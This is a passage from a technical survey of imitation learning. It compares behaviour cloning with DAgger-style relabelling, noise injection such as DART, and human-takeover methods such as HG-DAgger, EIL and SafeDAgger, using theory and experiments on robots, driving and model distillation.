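| 0.05 | 100 | 0.6% | 187 | 1.11 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 0.0035% | 31,600 | 1.11 |

Sriraman and colleagues also prove that no offline method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. However, their lower bound is multiplied by an extra η, which makes it smaller than the upper bound. For 5 per cent noise and T = 100, the lower bound gives a factor of about 9 and the upper bound gives 187, ignoring constants.

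The right-hand column says how a small error on the learner's own states translates into performance, but the learner still has to achieve that small error. The algorithm NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning) does so by weighting policies according to how well they predict the expert's answers, much as STAGGER does, but it allows for the noise. In each round it runs a single policy drawn according to the weights and asks the noisy expert about every state visited. The guarantee requires on the order of

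T² ln|Π|/(ε²(1 − η)²)

rollouts to reach an expected squared distance of ε. This covers experts whose intended policy is itself random.

NAIL's polynomial bound is not always smaller than the exponential offline bound. In the same general case, with 5 per cent noise and ignoring constants and confidence terms, the offline bound is about a third of NAIL's at T = 100 and becomes larger only from about T = 134. The advantage of asking is clearer when π* is deterministic. For that case, a variant called NAILGUN has a bound that does not depend on T, and it does not require the noise to be known. It does require the right action to remain the most common answer in every state, so that repeated questions can reveal it.

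**Adding numbers.** The first test used a small transformer that adds 31 numbers modulo 7 and writes the running total after each one. The noisy teacher replaced each total with a random digit with probability 0.2, and after its first wrong total every later digit was random. Only about 0.3 per cent of its solutions were entirely correct. Sriraman and colleagues compared cloning, standard on-policy distillation (in which a teacher scores or labels text that the student wrote) and a practical version of NAIL trained by gradient descent. The main difference between this version of NAIL and standard distillation is that its student always writes the most likely next symbol instead of sampling one at random.

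With the noisy teacher, NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and standard distillation learned nothing even after more than a million teacher interactions. Cloning learned fastest with a clean teacher, as the theory of Foster and colleagues would suggest.

So asking about the learner's own states was not enough in this task, because the teacher's labels also became random once the student had written a wrong total, and a student that samples its symbols keeps making such errors. A student that writes its most likely symbol can learn to get the first total right, then receive useful labels for the second, and so on. The assumption that a single error makes the teacher's labels random was deliberately harsh. In some shorter or less noisy versions of the task, a little noise helped cloning, possibly because the student saw more unusual states.

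The result is less clear on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems. The teacher, a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, solved 59.89 per cent of the problems. The student, a 270-million-parameter version, solved 9.09 per cent before training. With this teacher, every method that trained on the student's own text beat cloning by a wide margin, and the best reached about 40 per cent. Because the student is smaller than the teacher, misspecification may explain part of that margin.

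Sriraman and colleagues created the noisy teacher by raising the same model's sampling temperature to 4, which made its choices so random that it solved no problems. Cloning and standard distillation failed completely with this teacher, but NAIL still improved the student when the teacher scored the student's candidate symbols. The paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether NAIL also worked when the student trained on symbols sampled from the teacher.

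The teacher's score of zero understates how much a student could learn from it. Raising the temperature makes sampled text nonsensical but doesn't change how the teacher ranks the possible next symbols. A student can use that ranking if it is given the teacher's probabilities, but sampled text alone is mostly noise. The theorems also assume a fixed mixture of good actions and slips, which raising the temperature doesn't produce, so the experiment tests the general idea more than the proof.

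### Steering angles and other continuous actions

A steering angle is a real number, so a learned policy will almost never output exactly the same angle as the expert. Nearly every drive then contains a disagreement, which makes a proof that counts drives without any disagreement no longer useful. A realistic goal is only to keep the learner's actions close to the expert's.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that a small distance on the expert's states may not be enough, even in systems that look easy to control. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The system is stable in a strong sense: the effect of any nudge dies away exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. The learner's policy must be simple, which means that it is smooth, depends only on the current state, and is either deterministic or adds the same kind of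 random noise everywhere. If ε is the training error achievable with the available demonstrations, there are tasks where the error in use is at least of order

min(1.05^T ε, a constant).

The constant depends on how smooth the learner's policy has to be. For T = 100 the multiplier is about 131, and for T = 200 it is about 17,000. The bound applies to every offline algorithm that returns a simple policy, including inverse reinforcement learning without practice and offline reinforcement learning that is given the cost function.

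The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. Near the target, the state has two coordinates, and only the second changes in the demonstrations. On those states, both systems behave identically, and so do their experts. Copying the expert there also changes how the first coordinate behaves, because the expert's action cancels a link between the coordinates that would otherwise help keep one of the systems stable. The learner then has to control the first coordinate with a response it has never seen.

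Let that response be a times the deviation in the first coordinate. For one choice of the paper's parameters, each step multiplies the deviation by

- 1.5 + a in system 1, which is stable only for a between −2.5 and −0.5;
- a − 0.875 in system 2, which is stable only for a between −0.125 and 1.875.

No value of a works for both systems. The best compromise is a = −0.3125, but the deviation then grows by about 19 per cent per step in either system, so a deviation of 0.001 would exceed 1 after 41 steps. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but then the learner would not be copying the expert.

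Asking the expert would solve the problem in this example, because the two experts respond in opposite directions to a deviation in the first coordinate. The learner could tell from one label at such a state which system it is in, and a DAgger learner would collect that label soon after it started to drift. The paper proves results only for offline learning and leaves open the benefits and limits of practice in the environment.

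The result is worse for systems that are unstable without the expert. The lower bound is then of order min(2^T ε, 1) for every offline method and every kind of policy, including policies with memory. A training error of one in a million could become a complete failure after about 20 steps. But the proof needs a state with many dimensions, at least 43 for T = 100, and some simple one-dimensional unstable systems are easy to imitate.

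### Offline remedies for continuous control

Simple policies fail on the stable systems because one smooth response has to suit both possibilities. A less restricted policy can vary its response. Suppose the next deviation is the action plus either r or −r times the current deviation, where r is above 1 and the learner doesn't know the sign. A policy that alternates between adding and subtracting r times the deviation will use the right sign within two steps, which brings the deviation to zero. A policy with memory can work out the sign from a single step.

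Choosing the sign at random also works most of the time. Each step has a one-half chance of removing the deviation and otherwise multiplies it by 2r. With r = 1.1, only one run in 1,024 still has a deviation after ten steps, but that deviation has grown about 2,700-fold. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves a related limit for a broad class of smooth random policies. These policies can avoid some of the exponential growth, but a measure that weights large errors more heavily still improves more slowly with additional data than the training error.

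These invented strategies may help explain two popular techniques in robot learning. One is the diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers and can represent a choice between two very different actions. Engineers usually justify using it by pointing out that human demonstrators do the same task in different ways. The proof suggests that it could be useful even when the expert always does the task the same way.

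The other technique is action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them all out before observing the state again. During a chunk, a deviation can't influence the next action, so the policy can't make it worse. If the system is stable by itself, the deviation shrinks until the next observation. The paper tested this on a system built for the proof. Ordinary cloning with squared error drifted badly, and a diffusion policy did better. Diffusion policies with chunks of four or eight actions did better still, and their errors didn't grow exponentially. Random actions eventually beat all the learned policies, because the system settles down unless it is persistently disturbed.

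Chunking has no such advantage in an unstable system, where deviations grow while the policy executes a chunk without observing the state. The lower bound for unstable systems applies to chunked policies too. The experiments are also small simulations of a system designed to make cloning fail, so they support the explanation but don't show how much chunking helps a real robot.

Better data can remove the need for a special policy. If the expert's states are spread smoothly in every direction and the expert keeps the system stable, ordinary cloning works even when the system would be unstable on its own. If the training error is small enough, the learner's error when it runs then grows at most in proportion to T, apart from a term for the poorly covered edges of the data. In the two-system example, such data would include deviations in the first coordinate, so the learner could learn the right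 response to them.

One way to spread out the data is to disturb the expert's motion with random noise during the demonstrations. The recorded label must still be the action the expert intended for the state it was pushed into. Noise was harmful in the model of the slipping expert because the recorded labels contained the slips. Adding noise to the learner's actions instead does not avoid the lower bound if the noise is the same in every state.

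### Applying a worst-case proof to one task

These lower bounds show that any algorithm of the given kind does badly on some task, which can be different for each algorithm. In the two-system example, a learner that happens to choose a = −1.5 removes any deviation in system 1 in a single step, but more than doubles it at each step in system 2. An engineer who only works with system 1 might conclude that cloning is perfect. The proof rules out a guarantee that covers both systems, but it doesn't establish how common either kind is.

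An upper bound applies to every task that meets its conditions, but an engineer can rarely check whether a network's value class contains the expert's value function or whether slips follow a fixed distribution. Even when the conditions hold, numbers such as OVI's T^5 are far too large to use in planning an experiment.

The mechanisms in the proofs are more useful because they suggest what to measure. An engineer can run the cloned policy over longer and longer horizons to see how fast its error grows. The expert can also label a small sample of the states the policy reaches. If the policy disagrees with the expert about as rarely on those states as on held-out demonstrations, and the recovery cost is small, further relabelling would correct little. Validation loss can't replace this check, because in the continuous-control experiments it kept falling during training while the policy's error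 when run went up.

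## Controlled comparisons of relabelling and plain demonstration

A controlled comparison trains the same kind of learner on the same task with the same expert and changes only how the data are collected. Ross and colleagues published three such tests of the original DAgger algorithm in 2011. Relabelling beat cloning in all three, but every learner was linear and only one expert was a person.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

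The first test used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the steering labels. The learner was a linear function that turned the colours of a 25-by-19-pixel image into a joystick position five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labels, and after the first round the learner always drove alone.

With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds, and it never did after 15. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the driver's laps were nearly identical and gave little information about how to recover from a mistake. SMILe's mixture of policies still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. The game put a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, which made recovery easier.

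In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the results of its moves. The learner had one linear classifier for each of four buttons. Each of the 20 rounds added 5,000 labels. The score was the distance Mario covered on randomly generated stages, which averaged about 4,250 units in length.

A Mario agent trained by behavioural cloning often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations never showed what to do right next to an obstacle. Relabelling added examples of this once the learner had got stuck.

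In this test, Ross and colleagues also varied β_i, the probability that the expert acts at each step. Halving β_i every round gave a distance of 3,030, and stopping the expert's actions after the first round gave 2,980. They suggest that a learner acting alone spent much of the early rounds stuck in one place, filling the dataset with near-identical states, while an occasional expert action freed it. But the difference is only about 1 per cent of a stage, and halving was the best of nine schedules they tried. Learning was much slower with β_i = 0.9^(i−1), under which the expert still chose about 14 per cent of the actions in the last round, and the score was still rising when the experiment ended.

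Handwriting recognition gives the cleanest comparison of the three. The learner predicts the letters of a word from left to right, using the image of the current letter and its own guess at the previous one. The correct letter doesn't depend on that guess, so relabelling requires no new labels from the expert, and both methods use the same images and labels. Cloning always trains with the correct previous letter as input, while DAgger trains with the learner's guesses.

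Accuracy was 82 per cent without the previous letter, 83.6 per cent with cloning and 85.5 per cent with DAgger. Cloning therefore gained less than half as much from the extra clue as DAgger did. A version of SEARN that replaced the whole policy in every round did about as well as DAgger. Ross and colleagues attribute SEARN's result to a weak feedback loop, because the learner's guesses affect only a small part of the input.

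### Learners that can match the expert

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) tested whether relabelling loses its advantage when the learner can represent the expert's policy. The experiment used 100 generated grid worlds of 15 by 15 squares, each with one goal worth 10 points and penalties of 10 points on 8 per cent of the squares. The expert was an exact planning algorithm. At each of 30 steps, the robot moved to the wrong neighbouring square with probability 0.16.

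With a linear classifier, relabelling outperformed demonstration, although neither method matched the expert. With decision trees 100 levels deep, both methods reached the expert's score at the same rate. They also performed similarly when each label had a 30 per cent chance of being random, but needed more data.

These ties are consistent with Foster and colleagues' later proof that demonstrations can be enough when the policy class contains the expert. However, the grid worlds also made demonstrations unusually informative, because they showed the expert recovering many times. Random moves pushed the expert off its intended path about five times in a 30-step run, and only about one run in 190 went exactly as intended.

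Relabelling did worse than demonstration in a second simulation. A robot that moves like a sliding weight starts at the point (−15, −10) and has 35 steps to reach the origin. Its mass is 1, except in a region well past the goal, where both coordinates exceed 12 and its mass is 4. The expert uses a different linear rule in that region, but the learner can fit only one linear rule overall.

The demonstrations stayed in the first region, and cloning converged to the expert's performance on average over 200 trials. The relabelling learner overshot into the second region and collected labels there. It then had to fit one rule to both regions and never converged to the expert's performance. No single policy in the class does well on all the collected data, so ε_N in the 2011 proof stays large.

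Laskey and colleagues also proved that unlimited data may not correct such a failure. In their example, each run has three choices, and the learner adopts one of two policies, "always left" or "always right", whichever agrees with more of the expert's labels. The expert starts by going left. In one version, this first move slips with probability 1/4 and takes the robot to the right-hand side, where the expert goes right twice. Otherwise the expert goes left twice more. An average run therefore contains 2.5 left labels and 0.5 right labels, so with enough demonstrations the learner adopts "always left", the better policy.

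If training starts with a single demonstration in which the robot slipped, two of the three labels are "right", so the learner adopts "always right". Every later rollout goes to the right-hand side and receives the labels left, right, right, so "right" remains the majority label. The probability of starting this way is 1/4 with one demonstration and 1/256 with four. The example is a better argument for starting with several demonstrations than for avoiding relabelling.

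### Why people mislabel

Both simulations used programs as experts. For a test with people, Laskey and colleagues recruited ten students who knew robotics but not the learning algorithms. The robot, guided by an overhead camera, had to push one of four objects until its centre was at least 10 centimetres from the others. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations by driving the robot with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and relabelled 40 rollouts, in an order that varied between students. To relabel a rollout, the student watched it at half speed and used a mouse to indicate the movement the robot should have made.

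After 60 trajectories, the networks trained on demonstrations alone succeeded in about 60 per cent of their tests, compared with 40 per cent for those trained partly on relabelled rollouts, with 30 tests per network. The relabelling networks also had larger errors on held-out data from their own training sets. For arm extension, their error was 3.4 millimetres, compared with 2.1 for the demonstration networks. This could mean that the states the relabelling networks reached were harder to learn, that the labels were worse, or both.

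In a follow-up test of the labels alone, five of the students each gave five more demonstrations and then tried to reproduce their own commands with the mouse. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for arm extension. The students were labelling states from their own driving, so unfamiliar situations cannot explain the mismatch.

A driver turns the wheel, sees how the car responds and adjusts, so a poor first movement lasts only a moment. Someone labelling a recording gets no response from the car and has to imagine what each command would do. Laskey, Lee and Goldberg (2017) describe this as quite unnatural in *DART*, a blog post on the group's later work, and suggest that it adds systematic noise to the labels. Random errors can average out, as they did in the grid worlds, but more data would not correct a consistent error, such as always asking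 for too small a movement.

The study gave relabelling only two rounds of 20 rollouts, while the kart learner had 20 rounds. The first batch came from a policy trained on only 20 demonstrations, so many of the states in it may have been irrelevant to the final policy. Skill with the interface may also matter. The same group had earlier used DAgger to train a robot to push through clutter with a 90 per cent success rate, but found that most other people struggled to give the feedback.

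### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Adding noise to the expert's commands during demonstrations, as mentioned earlier for continuous control, produces examples of recovery without relabelling. The conference paper *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), which has the same short title as the blog post, presents a way to choose the noise.

Too little noise shows few recoveries, while too much takes the robot into states the learner would never reach. The noise should therefore resemble the errors of the finished policy, which does not exist yet. DART estimates them by training a provisional policy on the first demonstrations and comparing its actions with the expert's:

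Σ̂ = the average over recorded steps of (a_learner − a_expert)(a_learner − a_expert)ᵀ.

DART's noise covariance matrix records how large the provisional policy's errors are in each control and whether errors in different controls tend to occur together. If the typical error is 0.2 in steering and 0.05 in throttle, the variances are 0.04 and 0.0025, so most of the noise goes into steering. The engineer then scales the matrix to allow for larger errors when the policy runs alone. Tripling it increases the typical disturbance by about 73 per cent. DART collects more demonstrations with this noise, retrains on all the data and can repeat the process.

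The theory behind DART bounds the difference between the loss on the noisy demonstrations and the loss when the learner runs by

T√(KL/2),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the learner's trajectories differ from the noisy expert's. For a deterministic expert without noise, KL is infinite if the learner makes any error, because the expert would never produce that trajectory. Gaussian noise in every control makes it finite. The proof that noise improves the bound therefore covers even tiny amounts of noise, which may make little practical difference. With losses of at most 1 per step, the bound is informative only when KL is below 2. Laskey and colleagues also note that noise brings no improvement if the learner has enough data and can represent the expert perfectly.

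"DART: Noise Injection for Robust Imitation Learning" compared DART, DAgger and behavior cloning on four simulated robots. The experts and learners were neural networks of the same design. DART matched DAgger on all four robots, while cloning did worse on Walker and Humanoid. DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time on Humanoid, but this version of DAgger retrained after every demonstration. A version that retrained less often saved time but did worse on Walker and Humanoid.

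DART's larger advantage was that the robot performed better during data collection. On Humanoid, DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5 per cent, whereas the policies DAgger ran earned over 80 per cent less than the expert. A physical robot running DAgger's policies might have fallen many times. The shape of the noise also mattered, since noise of a fixed size in every direction performed poorly.

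Four people then used DART to train a Toyota robot to reach a mustard bottle behind other objects in a cupboard. Each policy had 40 demonstrations, the first 10 without noise. Cloning succeeded 49 per cent of the time and DART 79 per cent. Doubling the variance of DART's noise reduced its success rate to 72 per cent, possibly because the extra noise made the robot harder to control. This study did not include relabelling, and its task differed from the one in the ten-person study, so the two studies don't show which method works better with people.

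According to the blog post, DART also helped a bed-making robot trained on 50 demonstrations. One of the robot's policies had to decide whether to try again or move to the other side of the bed, but ordinary demonstrations rarely included a failed attempt. With unfamiliar objects on the bed, the robot covered 97 per cent of the bed with the sheet when trained with DART and 63 per cent when trained with cloning.

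### Estimating the noise after the demonstration

DART still requires the expert to control a robot that keeps deviating from their commands. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) adds the disturbances to recordings afterwards. It starts with 500 demonstrations, plus corrections from an expert who takes over when the robot is stuck or close to a collision. Software shifts states from the corrections by random amounts and labels each shifted state with a smooth movement back to the recorded path. Pomerleau similarly shifted road images, but he chose the shifts by hand, while Wang and Kantor estimate their size from the policy's errors.

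They compare the policy's predicted movements with the expert's along the recordings to find the directions of the errors. The size of the errors is harder to find, because a poor policy soon diverges when it runs alone. It may also pass an obstacle on the opposite side from the expert, and its distance from the expert's path is then no longer a useful measure of error.

They therefore run blends of the expert and the policy in a simulator. Their diffusion policy would normally start from random numbers, but here it starts from the expert's action with some noise added. A little noise gives a result close to the expert's action, and a lot gives one close to the policy's own. They model the distance x at which the robot settles from the expert's path as

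x = Ws/(s + k(1 − s)),

where s runs from 0 for the expert alone to 1 for the policy alone, and k is the strength of the expert's pull relative to the policy's. W is the drift they want to know. For k = 3 and s = 0.5, x is a quarter of W. Fitting this curve to 13 blends, after discarding any that diverge, gives an estimate of W.

In a simulated task with a flat three-jointed arm, corrections alone gave a success rate of 79.9 per cent after one round and 87.3 per cent after five. Adding the estimated noise raised these rates to 82.0 and 89.3 per cent. The average gain over all rounds was 2.8 points, in five repeats. The estimated noise matched the best fixed noise level without a search for it. Large noise worked best in the first round and small noise in later ones, as expected if the policy's errors shrink. By the fifth round, the largest fixed level was worse than no noise.

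The results are less certain in a three-dimensional task, where a robot arm has to reach an engine lever using camera images. Noise raised success from 57.4 to 68.8 per cent after one round and from 58.1 to 63.4 per cent after two. The second gain could be due to chance, since there were three repeats and the standard errors in that round were 4 to 5 points. Most failures were collisions in the first second, so the expert had little opportunity to give corrections.

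The experiment isolates the effect of noise well, because both versions use the same corrections. It provides weaker evidence about how corrections compare with demonstrations. On the flat task, success rose from 68.0 per cent with the original demonstrations to 79.9 per cent with one round of corrections, but no group received an equal amount of additional demonstration.

### Equal numbers of labels and unequal work

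*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* does match the amounts in its object-retrieval experiment. Every policy had the same recurrent network and received 10,000 training updates. The table gives success rates on 511 simulated test scenes, averaged over three runs.

| Labelled states | Number of labels | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's rollouts only | 26,373 | 66.7% |
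| Student's rollouts only | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Teacher's rollouts only | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| Both, after three rounds of DAgger | 111,555 | 90.7% |

Demonstration with four times as many labels still did worse than relabelling. But the 26,373 labels on the student's states do not include the labels needed to train the student before it could produce useful rollouts. The comparison at 111,555 labels does include them, and relabelling still leads by 11.9 points. DAgger's first round brought most of the improvement, reaching 87.1 per cent. The next two rounds added about 2 points each, with confidence intervals that include zero.

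The teacher was a program that could see every object, so each label took the same effort wherever the student went. A person who spent five seconds on each label would need about 155 hours to provide 111,555 labels, and the ten-person study suggests that those labels would be less consistent than the program's.

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared human corrections with additional demonstrations in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*. They trained a large pretrained policy on 200 demonstrations to control two robot arms with 20-jointed hands, then added either more demonstrations or corrections in which an operator took over a failing rollout. Corrections gave higher success rates on all four tasks where corrections were possible, at totals of both 250 and 300 episodes. For passing a marker between hands, the first 50 corrections raised success from 10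 to 65 per cent and the next 50 to 70 per cent, with 20 trials per policy.

However, 100 corrections took about 3.9 hours of work and 100 demonstrations took 2.0, so the time spent on the corrections could have produced about 195 demonstrations. A correction episode took about twice as long as a demonstration, so the ratio C, which Li and Zhang use for single labels, would be about 2 for whole episodes. Training also drew half of every batch from the newest corrections, although they made up only a fifth or a sixth of the episodes. Some of the gain may come from this extra weight.

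Researchers who propose a method usually choose its tests, so the tasks in these experiments are not a random sample either. Wang and Kantor built their own simulator, partly because existing benchmarks lacked the clutter needed to expose compounding error. The DART simulations kept only 50 labelled states from each demonstration to make imitation harder. Some members of Zhu's team work for the company that makes the robot hands, and all the team's tasks involve the same marker. Such choices help show how a method works, but they make the average gain across papers a poor predictor of the gain on a new task.

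*A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) reports one of the few null results. It added DAgger to two animal-tracking tasks where cloning had an accuracy of zero. A program labelled 50 rollouts per task, in which the learner chose 90 per cent of the actions. After further training, accuracy was still zero, and the policy placed no markers in any of 60 test runs. The study attributes this failure to the difficulty of the tasks and rules out compounding errors as the cause. But the test used only one round of data collection, and a policy that rarely places a marker gives the expert few chances to label what should follow one.

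## Takeovers and requests for help in place of labelling every state

The original DAgger algorithm needs the expert's action at every step of every rollout. A program can supply these labels easily, but a person can't keep up for long. The simulator in Zhang and Cho's *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016) runs at 30 decisions per second, so one minute of driving would need 1,800 labels. Several later methods let the learner drive and have the person take control only at certain moments. In some methods the person chooses these moments, and in others a program does.

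### Why people struggle to label every step

Labelling every state has another problem besides workload. The ten-person labelling study found that people often fail to reproduce their own commands when the robot doesn't respond to them. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that people need real control of the vehicle to give good labels. When control switches at random between expert and learner, only some of the person's commands reach the car, which feels like a delay in the steering. People adapt to the delay by changing how they drive, and the learner then copies the altered driving. Switching can also be dangerous, because two controllers that are each stable can become unstable when control keeps passing between them.

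Early rollouts on a real road are risky because a poorly trained policy is driving. A higher mixing probability gives the person more control, but it also makes the data more like ordinary demonstrations. Kelly and colleagues doubt that engineers can find a good compromise in advance, and searching for one on a real car means more unsafe drives.

### Letting the person take over

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) gives the person uninterrupted control for as long as they want it:

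```
D ← expert demonstrations
learner_1 ← policy trained on D
for i = 1, 2, ..., N:
    let learner_i drive while the expert watches
    whenever the expert judges the situation unsafe:
        the expert takes over, drives back to safety
        and returns control to learner_i
    D ← D together with the states and expert actions
        from these takeovers
    learner_(i+1) ← policy trained on all of D
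```

The training loss is the same as in behaviour cloning. HG-DAgger discards the steps on which the learner drove.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles. Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from a policy trained on 10,000 expert labels and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, collision and road-departure rates fell faster and more steadily with HG-DAgger than with the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, and Kelly and colleagues suspect the apparent steering delay was the cause. DAgger's mixing probability was still 0.44 in the last round, so control switched between the expert and the learner at about every second step. The experiment therefore compares takeovers with random switching, and doesn't test DAgger with the learner driving alone.

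Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car that drove among simulated obstacles. In tests, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions or road departures. The DAgger policy had one of each, and the cloned policy had one collision and six departures. The DAgger and cloning tests each covered only about a kilometre. A policy that crashes once per kilometre on average would get through a one-kilometre test without crashing about 37 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues treat these results as no more than encouraging.

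The HG-DAgger expert also has to watch the car between takeovers, so comparing methods by number of labels leaves out some of the expert's effort. HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person can't recognise danger and react in time.

### What takeovers leave out

The 2011 proof depends on how often the learner disagrees with the expert in the states the learner visits. With HG-DAgger, the expert partly determines those states by taking over. In every rollout without a takeover, the learner drives alone. If the expert takes over in a fraction q of rollouts, the distance between the state distribution under shared control and the one the learner would produce alone is therefore at most 2q, measured as in the 2011 proof.

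The missing labels are a more serious problem. If the expert takes over in one rollout in ten, for 10 of its 100 steps, only 1 per cent of all steps receive a label. The learner might disagree with the expert on many of the unlabelled steps, and there would be no record of it in the data.

People also tend to take over late, after the learner's mistakes have already taken the car to the verge. HG-DAgger has no labels for the steps that led there, so the new data show how to return from the verge but not how to avoid it.

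Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues constructed an extreme case with two decisions. Going left at the first decision leads to a state where the expert always takes over and goes left again, while going right avoids the need for help. A policy that goes left both times matches every takeover, so HG-DAgger's loss on this data is zero, yet the expert has to take over in every rollout. Demonstrations of the first decision would correct this. Kelly and colleagues' version of HG-DAgger starts with demonstrations, so the example applies mainly when there are few of them or takeover data outweigh them.

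### Treating non-intervention as information

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) also learns from the moments when the expert chooses not to intervene. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues introduced it in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), and their *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021) added more proofs and experiments. The researchers assume that the expert has a standard for good enough driving, leaves the learner alone while it meets that standard, and takes over as soon as it doesn't.

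The learner assigns a score Q(s, a) to each action a in state s and picks the action with the lowest score. A fixed number B separates good enough actions from bad ones. Training adds up three losses:

- For the learner's steps well before a takeover, which count as good enough: max(0, Q(s, a) − B).
- For its last steps before a takeover, which count as bad: max(0, B − Q(s, a)).
- For the expert's steps, where a is the expert's action: the sum over all other actions a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)), multiplied by a chosen weight.

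When B = 0, for example, an action that scores 0.3 has a loss of 0.3 if the expert did not intervene, and a loss of 0 if the expert took over right after it.

The engineer has to decide how many steps before a takeover count as bad. If the number is too small, some of the driving that led to the failure is treated as acceptable. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps as bad, which is how far ahead their controller planned. They could also mark the expert's first few steps as bad, in case the car was still in trouble.

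EIL has its own guarantee, based on the same no-regret argument as DAgger's. Each takeover counts as the end of the learner's rollout, so the states before it come from the learner alone. The best policy in the sequence has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N on the states it reaches and in the takeovers it causes. This bound holds even if the expert only presses an emergency stop and never shows what to do. The guarantee is about driving well enough to avoid takeovers, and it doesn't imply that the learner will match the expert's total cost.

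As written, all three losses are also zero if every action in every state has a score of exactly B, even though the policy has learned nothing. A low loss is evidence of good driving only if something else rules out this solution, such as a required margin between good and bad scores.

In simulation, EIL needed fewer expert labels and fewer total steps than HG-DAgger, DAgger or cloning. The expert was a program with the same kind of scoring rule as the learner, so the learner could match it exactly. Learning slowed both when the expert intervened too early, which kept the learner from reaching informative states, and when it rarely intervened, which gave the learner too little guidance.

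A human expert then supervised a real one-tenth-scale car as it learned to take a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions after 560 steps, 223 of them driven by the expert, while EIL needed 1,120 steps, 311 of them driven by the expert. But after 24 rounds, the HG-DAgger policy weaved from side to side, and its steering was about 60 per cent jerkier than EIL's. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to HG-DAgger training mostly on sharp recovery manoeuvres. EIL's data was more balanced because it included the learner's smooth driving between takeovers.

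EIL depends on the expert applying a consistent standard. In a racing game, the expert was a trained network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking images. EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first but then stopped improving.

### Predicting disagreement with the expert

A supervisor who has to watch constantly can't do other work or look after many robots. Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger therefore trains a second network, the safety policy, to decide when the expert should drive. It hands over when it predicts that

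‖π(s) − π*(s)‖² > τ,

where π(s) and π*(s) are the learner's and the expert's steering angles. The training labels for the safety policy come from states where the expert's answer is known. It adds only two layers on top of features that the driving network already calculates, so it is cheap to run, but it needs retraining in every round. Steering ranged from −1 to 1 and τ was 0.0025, which means that a difference of more than 0.05 counted as unsafe.

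The experiment used a programmed expert, seven training tracks and three test tracks. After three rounds, the SafeDAgger policy completed every lap of the test tracks without help. Zhang and Cho gave DAgger the same number of added training examples, picked at random from up to 390,000 states per round, and it improved more slowly. This suggests that difficult states are more useful than typical ones. During testing, a policy trained only on demonstrations also completed all its laps when the safety policy could call on the expert, which drove for 7 per cent of the time without traffic and 11 per cent with traffic.

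Zhang and Cho state that SafeDAgger keeps much of DAgger's guarantee if τ gradually rises until the learner drives all the time, though they kept τ fixed in their experiments. But the expert labels only the states that the safety policy flags as unsafe. If τ were high enough for the learner to drive all the time, the policy would flag no states and the expert would add no new labels. The same rule can also leave the safety policy's mistakes uncorrected, because the expert never labels a dangerous state that the policy wrongly classifies as safe.

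### Disagreement among several networks

The learner's action can be close to the expert's by coincidence. Suppose five networks trained on the same task propose steering angles of −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 degrees. Their average is 0, which may match the expert's choice, but the spread suggests that the learner is unreliable in that state.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, use this spread as a measure of doubt. The learner may act only if both

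‖ā − a_expert‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ,

where ā is the networks' average action and σ² is the variance of their proposals. Otherwise the expert acts. The second condition assumes that experts usually keep away from danger, so a state unlike the training data is more likely to be near it. The computing cost grows in proportion to the number of networks.

Menda and colleagues tested each condition alone on the task of balancing an inverted pendulum. They set the thresholds so that both conditions let the learner act in equally large sets of states. The variance condition kept the learner close to states in the training data. The difference condition also let it act in scattered, often dangerous regions where it agreed with the expert by chance. On a simulated running robot, the variance condition produced better learners for the same loss of performance during training. Using both conditions made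 training safer, but improved on the better single condition only slightly, and only at some settings.

As *CubeDAgger* (2025) points out, EnsembleDAgger needs an action from the expert at every step. It therefore protects the robot without reducing the labelling work. But it avoids one weakness of takeover data, because the expert labels good states too.

*DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) uses the learner's uncertainty to reduce the number of labels needed. The learner drives alone, and after the rollout the expert labels only the states where the network's predicted actions varied most. This variance is measured by running a single network repeatedly with different parts switched off at random, which avoids training several networks. In a racing game, all five runs succeeded with 20 per cent of states labelled, compared with two of five when the states were chosen at random.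 At 40 per cent, random choice did just as well. On a simulated running robot, labelling 10 per cent of states matched DAgger's performance.

The learner still acts unsupervised, and if it is confidently wrong, the method may never request the label the learner needs. Haridas and colleagues suspect this happened when they started without demonstrations, since 30 of the 50 rollouts failed in similar ways.

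### Thresholds that go out of date

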